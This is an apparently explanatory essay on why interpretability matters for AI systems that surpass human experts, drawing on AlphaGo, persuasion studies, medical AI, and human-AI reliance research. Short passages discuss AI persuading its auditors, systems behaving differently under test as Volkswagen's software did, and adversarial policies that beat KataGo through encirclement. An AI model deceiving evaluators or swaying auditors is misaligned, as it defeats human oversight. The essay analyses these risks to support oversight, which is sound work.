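# Why interpretability matters for AI systems that exceed human experts

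## Superhuman systems and the kinds of explanation they can be asked for

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, by examining its internal workings or its behaviour. The usual argument for it concerns decisions that a person could have made. For example, an applicant rejected by a lender's software wants to know why, as does a doctor whose software marks a scan as cancerous. Some AI systems now outperform the best human experts at particular tasks, and even an expert may be unable to judge the reasons behind such a system's answer. Researchers still want explanations so that people can know when to trust the systems, learn from them and oversee them.

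A much-discussed case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo stopped playing around a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, farther from the edge than professionals normally play that shape. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) cites a report in the magazine Wired that the commentators could not begin to judge the move's merits. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a viewer of the English-language broadcast recalls that the professional Michael Redmond placed the stone on his display board and then moved it, assuming that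 whoever relayed the moves had made a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo chose the move using trained neural networks and search, not a rule that someone had written to recommend it. Google DeepMind's account of the program, *AlphaGo*, describes one network that selects moves, another that predicts the winner, and a search through possible continuations. The networks learned first from expert human games and then from games that AlphaGo played against versions of itself.

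In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) still calls the move decisive ten years later, saying that the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves on. Stronger Go programs do not support this. The main developer of KataGo, a freely available Go program, writes in the same online discussion that modern programs' evaluations of the position change little around move 37, and that both players had other moves about equally good. A recent KataGo network puts a weight of about 25% on the move before any search, so for that network it is an ordinary candidate. Anyone can rerun this analysis, which makes it better evidence about the position than Hassabis's recollection. It took a stronger program to correct both the experts who first thought this good move was a blunder and the admirers who later thought it won the game. The developer also doubts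 that anyone could usefully explain the case for the move in words, since it rests on a feel for which positions turn out well 50 to 100 moves later.

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professional Go players were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, although no one fully understood how some of these openings led to victory and copying them had not yet brought clearly consistent wins.

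### Superhuman at a stated task

A superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at a stated task. It may be worse than people at everything else; AlphaGo, for example, only played Go. Because the comparison is based on overall results, people may still do better in individual cases. KataGo's developer notes that professionals can occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but that no human outplays them through better long-term judgement.

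Superhuman performance now extends beyond games. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for set positions on British policy in text chats, and measured how far each chat moved the other person's agreement on a 0–100 scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

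A description of the task should include its conditions, though. In the first of these experiments, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers later gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The coached debaters then matched a version of the AI limited to human length and speed. The study therefore supports the claim that these models are superhuman at persuading people in unrestricted text chat, but not that they choose better arguments, word for word, than a champion debater.

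### Losing the comparison with one's own judgement

Experts usually test an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. A disagreement counts against a program that is weaker than the expert, but if the program is stronger, it more likely means that the expert has missed something. A text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, likens people who think they can spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. It adds that observers could describe early chess programs in psychological terms, such as having a poor understanding of the centre, but that such explanations vanished as the programs improved. People consult a superhuman system mainly for answers that experts would not have reached, and comparing those answers with an expert's cannot show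 whether they are right.

Tests of medical AI, for example, depend heavily on expert judgment. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) notes that many researchers have treated blinded grading by physicians as the gold standard for judging a language model's clinical reasoning. The paper introduces PrecepTron, a language model that its developers tuned on a small number of physicians' gradings until it scored answers about as consistently as physicians do. This makes the physicians' verdict cheap and repeatable, which is useful while physicians are the better judges. But PrecepTron would presumably also give a low mark to a correct diagnosis that physicians would reject.

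How much an expert loses depends on the task, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking the answer by multiplying 89 by 97 takes seconds. Two of the DeepMind systems that Hassabis lists produce answers that people can check even if they could not have found them. AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in a formal language, so a program can check each step of its proofs. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and a mathematician can confirm that it works by writing out the algebra.

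Other answers are hard to check even after the system has given them. If a system advises that a treatment will lengthen a patient's life, the doctor may wait years for the outcome and will never see how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. Some tasks involve both easy and hard checks. Anyone who knows how to count a Go board can see who won a game, but judging one move among two hundred is harder, and players were still arguing over move 37 long after the match. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure precisely how far people's opinions moved, but people cannot tell from that measurement whether the opinions moved closer to the truth. When people cannot check an answer, they can try to examine the process that produced it.

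### What there is to examine

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A large language model has billions of weights. The numbers that the units compute while the network processes one input, such as a board position or a sentence, are its activations. An engineer with access to the network can read every weight and activation but has no translation of those numbers into reasons. People call such a network a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs without understanding how it gets from one to the other.

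In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) distinguishes two things people may want from a model, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding the model's mechanism. In its strictest form, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that it always reaches the same solution. A post hoc explanation gives useful information about a decision without showing how the model reached it. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions this way, and that the process by which they decide may differ from the one by which they explain.

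No one can follow every calculation in a large neural network by hand. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would exclude any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. If people want superhuman systems, they will have to work with partial explanations. Five kinds matter most here.

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. A saliency map, a common version for images, highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect the output. On a chest scan, the map might highlight a shadow in the left lung. It applies only to that exact image, and Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. It also doesn't show what the network computed from the shadow.

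A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that represents one concept. If a layer has 500 units, its activations on one input form a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. A researcher might feed a chess network many positions with an exposed king and many with a safe one, then look for the direction that best separates the two groups of points. The position of a new point along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations. In this simple form, the method requires the researcher to already know the concept and supply examples of it.

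A sparse autoencoder needs no such examples. It is a separate, simpler network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few features:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f is a non-negative number giving that feature's strength in the current input. There may be many thousands of directions, but training discourages using many at once, so almost all the strengths are zero for any one input. A clause from a French tenancy agreement might come out as "French" at strength 6, "legal language" at strength 4 and "deadline" at strength 2, plus a remainder that the sum doesn't capture. Someone has to supply these labels by looking at the inputs on which a feature is strong and guessing what they have in common.

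Language models also produce explanations in words, such as a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. If a nurse asks for the dose for an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, the model may write that 18 times 15 is 270 and then answer 270 milligrams. The nurse can check the multiplication. The model uses the written steps as input when it produces its answer, so they can affect the answer, but they may not include everything that affected it.

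When a user asks a model why it recommended one treatment over another, the same network generates the explanation as a new output, after the recommendation. The explanation may reflect whatever led to the recommendation, or it may only resemble what a doctor would say if asked the same question.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its audience. Lipton describes a system in which nothing ensures that a plausible explanation is also faithful. Its designers trained an agent to choose actions that maximize reward, and trained a second model on human players' explanations to put the agent's situation into words. Suppose the agent steps left because doing so happened to precede a bonus during training, while human players in the same spot used to say that they were dodging an enemy.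 The commentary will mention the enemy, and a spectator will find this explanation sensible even though it is false.

A commentary system trained on the words of Go professionals would also have produced a reason for move 37, using the same concepts that had led professionals to think the move was a mistake. KataGo's developer similarly worries that human attempts at explanation may satisfy curiosity without explaining anything.

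Researchers can test an explanation's plausibility by asking its audience. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose testing its faithfulness by intervening on the model. If an explanation names the component a language model uses to compare two items while sorting a list, a researcher should be able to swap those items by altering that component, without changing unrelated behaviour. They also point out that an accurate explanation may be useless because its audience can't follow it.

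An expert's own knowledge offers some protection against a false explanation that sounds right, but it offers less when the system is superhuman, because the expert does not know what the right reasons would look like. The persuasion results make this problem more pressing. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with aims other than their users' could sway the people whose job is to audit them. Their experiments concerned British policy questions and charitable donations, not a model's account of itself, so applying the results to audits is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, since the same skill in assembling claims would help a model persuade people in both settings.

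### Trust, learning and oversight

The argument from trust is that people need to know something about how a stronger system reaches its answers to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The argument from learning is that a system that outperforms every expert probably uses knowledge no expert has, and people can acquire that knowledge by explaining the system. The argument from oversight is that people who cannot judge a system's answers need to examine its workings to detect and correct what it does wrong.

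Lipton shows why one should keep such arguments apart. Researchers had used the word "interpretability" for trust, for finding causes in data, for confidence that a model will cope with new conditions, for supplying information to human decision-makers and for fairness. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should use a specific definition, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Trust itself has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model performs well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model without an explanation. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does little harm if the model errs only where people err too, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage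 in keeping a person in charge.

Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability by whether its findings are actionable. A finding about a model is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. Their paper covers all three purposes. On trust, they note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of active pixels does not show. On oversight, they argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. On learning, they hold that once models exceed human expertise, interpretability also becomes a way to transfer knowledge from machines back to people. Their only evidence for this last claim is a case in which researchers extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero for grandmasters to learn. They also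 acknowledge earlier work suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, and a benchmark in which simpler techniques such as prompting often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

An explanation can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at another. A chess concept that makes a grandmaster stronger has worked as teaching, even if the program arrives at its moves in some other way. In oversight, the same mismatch could do harm, because someone looking for a hidden fault may stop once they have a satisfying explanation. The need for an explanation also depends on how easily people can check the answer. When a program can verify a proof line by line, nobody needs an explanation to trust the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the proof still does.

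## Trust: when a good record is enough without an explanation

Most people who ride in a lift or take a painkiller could not explain how it works. They are not being careless, because both have a long record of working. The argument from trust holds that a superhuman system needs more than a good record. It goes as follows:

1. People need some justification for relying on a system's answers.
2. A test record justifies relying on the system only in cases like those tested.
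3. People will use a superhuman system in cases unlike those tested.
4. They therefore need some further justification, and an explanation of how the system works can supply it.

Few people dispute that relying on an AI system needs a justification. Critics of the argument mostly say that better testing can make up for whatever the system's track record lacks, or that explanations are too unreliable to do so.

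### The case for relying on the record

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to establish neural networks, asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a human with an 80% cure rate, and the other was an AI with a 90% cure rate that could not explain how it worked. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. A ban would leave ten more of every 100 patients uncured. Hinton also thinks people are black boxes in much the same way. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports his example of a handwritten digit, which people can read without being able to say how.

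The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, questions such success rates because the patients with the most difficult conditions may have gone to the human surgeon. Suppose that both surgeons cure 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. If half of the human's patients are hard cases, the human's overall rate is 80%. If only a sixth of the AI's patients are hard cases, its rate is 90%, although it is no better at surgery. Assigning patients to the surgeons at random would remove this problem, so the objection applies only to badly gathered records. Mayo's other point, that a human surgeon who meets an anomalous case can throw out the usual formula and avert a disaster, is harder to answer.

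Doctors often rely on results alone. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says that doctors don't fully understand how most of the 4,900 drugs in routine use work, but trust them because randomised trials have shown their benefits. He thinks that judicious testing should be enough for AI models too. One model for predicting deaths in hospital gave weight to whether a priest had visited the patient. A clinician who saw that explanation might dismiss the model, because priests' visits don't cause deaths. But if such a model has been right nine times out of ten when predicting death within a day, that record is enough reason for the clinician to call the family.

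Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In medicine, the evidence that a treatment works is often stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it works.

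*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with medicines misguided, because medical tools differ in how well their users need to understand them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Doctors can also rely on a drug's record from another hospital, because patients' bodies work in much the same way in both places. An algorithm may depend on something peculiar to one hospital, such as how its staff fill in forms.

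Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's diagnosis if there is good evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable. This evidence includes checks of the program against its design and against real data, tests of whether its results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field.

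Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because a black box is typically explained with another algorithm, such as one that draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole. The researcher then needs a reason to believe that the heat map describes what the black box did, and the algorithm that drew it may be just as opaque. This is a good reason not to accept a heat map untested, but it does not rule out explanations in general. Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model, as Orgad and colleagues propose. An explanation that passes many such tests has a good record of its own, and a reliabilist should count it as evidence.

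Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable diagnosis does not settle what the doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing a patient has cancer but not in giving chemotherapy. Véliz and colleagues add that an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can examine. They may disagree with that judgement even if every prediction is right, so a record of accurate predictions would not help them. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, also want designers to let medical practitioners see how a model arrives at its recommendations, so that practitioners can engage with them critically.

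In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is a useful goal. People want it for other ends, such as justifying decisions, preventing discrimination and resolving disagreements between an algorithm and an expert, and Krishnan argues that there are often more direct ways to achieve these. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender's model discriminates can compare its decisions across groups of applicants and examine its training data.

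Disagreements between a superhuman system and human experts matter most, and the system's better record seems to be a reason to follow it. Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass medical practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something more important overrides it) to align their verdicts with the systems', even if the systems are black boxes. But an overall record doesn't show which of the system's answers are wrong. Suppose that an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. A doctor who always followed the AI would be right in 90% of cases. At least one of them is right in 98% of cases, so a doctor who could tell when the AI was wrong might gain up to eight percentage points. Experiments on users can test whether explanations help people to do this.

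Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run a black box at will is both. Shen starts from a contract, which specifies the inputs a system should handle, the tasks it should perform and what counts as success. The system's trustworthiness is then a probability:

P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

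Someone who can run the system on any input can collect whatever evidence they need about its behaviour without looking inside it. Unless the system is very simple, this is more useful than being able to look inside it but not run it. Programmers test even code they have read closely, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned that he had "only proved" a program "correct, not tried it".

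The claim that running the system is sufficient assumes that testers have the right inputs. Shen recognises that testers can estimate performance directly only if they have plenty of examples of the cases covered by the contract. Otherwise they have to infer it from other evidence, and this is the situation that the argument from trust is about. Shen concedes that interpretability can help here because it requires less data and can be useful before people have worked out exactly what they want from the system. For example, a researcher who discovers that an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by looking for spoons can predict that it will fail on pictures of sauce without spoons, and doesn't need to collect any such pictures. Evidence of this kind is better at showing that a system will fail than that it will succeed, because a classifier that looks for the right things may still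 go wrong for some other reason.

### What ten thousand successes show

Suppose a system has completed 10,000 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5% for n = 10,000. Any higher rate would make such a record even less likely.

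(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With n = 10,000, the upper bound is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses. Even with this impressive record, a system that people use a million times a day could fail 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

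The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the system, which may no longer be true if conditions change after the tests. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are doubtful, the algorithm correctly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps making the same diagnosis. Patients have unnecessary operations, and the mistake is hard to notice because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. An explanation showing that the algorithm used postcodes would also have helped, by giving someone a reason to recheck it when the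 factory closed.

Even if nothing changes, the record may provide little evidence about a particular group. If 200 of the 10,000 trials involved patients with asthma, the upper bound on the failure rate for those patients is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 50 times higher than the overall bound. If no trials involved patients with asthma, the record sets no bound for them.

A good record can also miss rare catastrophes. Suppose a system prescribes a fatal dose once in 50,000 uses. There is an 82% chance that 10,000 trials would include no fatal dose, but a million uses would lead to about 20 deaths. The formula also counts every failure equally. A bound of three in 10,000 may be good enough for misspelt labels but far too high for fatal doses.

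Finally, a system may behave differently when people test it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. However many laboratory tests such a car passed, the results would not have applied to the road. Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but this doesn't remove the problem. The Volkswagen software could have been deterministic, because its inputs in the laboratory differed from those on the road. Researchers exposed the discrepancy with a better test, measuring emissions while driving, which worked because the software did not detect it. Testers have less reason to expect a better test to work on a system that surpasses them at telling tests from real use, and detecting deliberate deception by such a system is a problem for oversight.

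### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, shares the critics' low opinion of explanations for black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same as the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can use a model simple enough to read. In her best-known example, a model made of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, commercial software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

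Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law might forbid black boxes whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Mayo replies that someone would still have to show that the two models were equally accurate, and that a model can be easy to read without having been properly validated. The proposal can therefore only supplement testing. It would also be less useful for superhuman systems than for software like COMPAS. It would ban Hinton's AI surgeon only if an interpretable one also cured 90% of patients. Nobody has built an interpretable Go program as strong as KataGo, and Shen notes that transparent models have not achieved the best performance in many other important applications. In Shen's view, a black box that is clearly better at fulfilling a contract is more trustworthy than a transparent model.

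### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case where Rudin's approach works well. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

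This was true in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received such good treatment that fewer of them died. But a hospital that relied on this pattern would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted. The researchers assumed that the neural network might have learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected the problem with asthma, but they worried that the network might contain similar problems that nobody had noticed.

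Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up separate scores for a patient's characteristics and for some pairs of characteristics. Doctors can view each score as a graph and correct it. The model had also learned to assign a lower risk of death to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. It was about as accurate as the black-box methods in the paper's comparison, so doctors would have lost little or no accuracy by using a model that they could read.

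More testing of the usual kind would not have found the fault. If the researchers had checked the neural network on another 10,000 patients from the same hospitals, patients with asthma would again have died less often, and the network's predictions would have looked correct. The test would have measured the risk of death with the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without it. A randomised trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the mistake, but only after patients had died at home. A simpler test would have been to change "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and watch the predicted risk fall. This requires no access to the network's internals, so Shen is right that an explanation was not strictly necessary. But the tester would have had to think of it, whereas anyone reading the rules would have come across the one about asthma.

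The explanation was useful because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could recognise the rule as a mistake about what would happen without treatment. If a model better than any doctor gives weight to a feature no doctor has considered, the same kind of explanation will show them the feature but not whether it is a mistake or a discovery. They would need to go back to testing to find out, although they would now know what to test.

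### The Go program that amateurs can beat

The Go program KataGo has an excellent record, and no human can match its usual play. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed while the attacking program played it repeatedly with access to its network's outputs. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

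The attacker's most effective strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the ring of stones KataGo has built. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and usually loses the game because it has lost so many stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player on an online server, without computer help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

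The 3/n bound could not have exposed this weakness because it applies to cases drawn at random, and positions of this kind hardly ever arise in ordinary games. KataGo could have played a very large number of games without revealing the weakness, but an opponent who knows about it can steer almost every game towards such a position. A failure that is very rare in testing can therefore become routine once someone has a reason to look for it.

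Testing did find the fault, but the test used a program that searched for failures instead of sampling typical games. Nobody had predicted the weakness from an explanation of KataGo. A commentary on its moves in Go professionals' terms would probably not have revealed it either, because KataGo plays ordinary positions so well that the commentary would have sounded right. This case supports Shen's view that people should focus on studying how systems behave.

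Attempts to fix the weakness give that view less support. KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different architecture. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original encirclement.

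Retraining seems to have taught the programs to handle particular positions without correcting the error in how they evaluate a ring of stones. One conjecture is that the network judges a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, and that this fails when the stones form a loop. If researchers could find this calculation inside the network, they could check directly whether a repair had fixed it instead of waiting for the next attack. So far this is only a reason to expect an explanation to help, because the published repairs did not use one.

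How much the weakness matters depends on who chooses the positions. A player who uses KataGo to review an ordinary game can rely on its record, since nobody is steering the game towards a ring. A bank that uses a superhuman system to detect fraud cannot rely on the system's record in the same way, because fraudsters will look for the cases it gets wrong.

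## How explanations change the way people rely on a stronger system

Someone who works with an AI system usually has to decide in each case whether to accept its answer, no matter how good its record is. Appropriate reliance means accepting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is different from being willing to accept advice. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A person who accepts every answer is fully willing to take its advice, but she relies on it appropriately in only 950 cases, because she also accepts its 50 mistakes.

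Reliance differs from trust. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as the extent to which the system influences someone. A doctor may say she trusts a program and then ignore its estimate, so a questionnaire about trust can't show whether explanations improve her decisions.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that researchers should judge reliance by whether a person deferred when the system was more likely to be right, rather than by how each case turned out. Suppose that two people submit identical loan applications, the system predicts that both will repay, and only one does. By the usual definition, the lender was right to accept the prediction for the applicant who repaid and wrong to accept it for the other, although the two applications were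 identical. Under Fok and Weld's standard, if a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999%, an unsure person should accept the system's answer, even if it later proves wrong. This standard judges people more fairly, but researchers still have to count the mistakes people catch to find out whether an explanation helps.

### Why explanations can raise acceptance without improving decisions

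A system can often give a credible explanation for a wrong answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the text that most influenced its decision. The review does praise the special effects, so the highlights look reassuring, but it ends by calling the film terrible. If explanations make right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, people will accept more of both.

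When a system is usually right, accepting more of its answers improves people's results even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and someone accepts 80% of each. She correctly accepts 760 answers and correctly rejects 10, for a total of 770 correct decisions. If explanations persuade her to accept 90% of each, the total rises to 855 + 5 = 860. This looks like a large improvement, but she would have made 950 correct decisions by accepting every answer.

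In every earlier study that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people did better with an AI's explained advice than alone, but the AI would have done better still without them. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

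Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people a chance of improving on the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that influenced the AI's answer or a passage that one of the researchers had chosen. For logic questions, it was a short written argument adapted from a test-preparation book. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy, and participants judging reviews could not earn the largest ones just by copying the AI.

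On beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions, people working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI alone or people alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

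The researchers also tried showing the best evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but when they doubted an answer they still had to find a better one, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

### When the AI is the stronger partner

Bansal and colleagues studied people and AI of similar ability, but a superhuman system is better at the task than the person using it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two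 was better alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
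|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is consistent with this. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%.

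Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that provided explanations and those that did not. They recommend that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into dividing tasks between people and AI. Their result is an average over many kinds of explanation, though, so a few kinds could still work.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That comparison can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because people who simply accept more answers from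 a stronger system will also outperform people without it. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

### When overriding pays

Some arithmetic shows why a weaker partner so easily does harm. Suppose that a person reviews the answers of the system that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. She overrides it 100 times, correcting 20 errors and spoiling 80 right answers. Together they score:

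950 + 20 − 80 = 890

Each override gains at most one correct answer if it falls on an error, and loses one if it falls on a right answer. If she makes k overrides and a share q of them fall on errors, the most she can gain is:

kq − k(1 − q) = k(2q − 1)

A person who overrides a stronger system improves on its accuracy only if more than half of her overrides fall on the system's errors. That is enough for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. When there are more options, she may replace one wrong answer with another. If she finds the right answer only half the time when she overrides an error, more than two thirds of her overrides must fall on errors.

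Her judgement was better than chance. Of the 100 answers she overrode, 20 were errors, compared with about five if she had picked at random. But there were 19 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even she had to be 19 times as likely to override an error as a right answer. She overrode 40% of the errors and about 8% of the right answers, which made her less than five times as likely. For her 20 corrections to produce a net gain, she would have had to spoil fewer than 20 right answers.

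In general, if a system is right in a share a of cases, overriding pays only when:

P(override | error) / P(override | right answer) > a / (1 − a)

As a system improves, a person needs an increasingly reliable sign of error to improve on its answers. On yes-or-no questions, reversing the system's answer whenever the sign appears raises accuracy only if the sign is sufficiently more likely to appear when the system is wrong than when it is right. The ratio of those two likelihoods must exceed 1.5 if the system is right 60% of the time, 19 if it is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time.

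To help people decide when to override a stronger system, an explanation has to reveal something that is common when the system is wrong and very rare when it is right. Strange-looking reasons are a poor sign of error in a superhuman system. A professional Go player who overrode every AlphaGo move that looked strange would have rejected some good moves.

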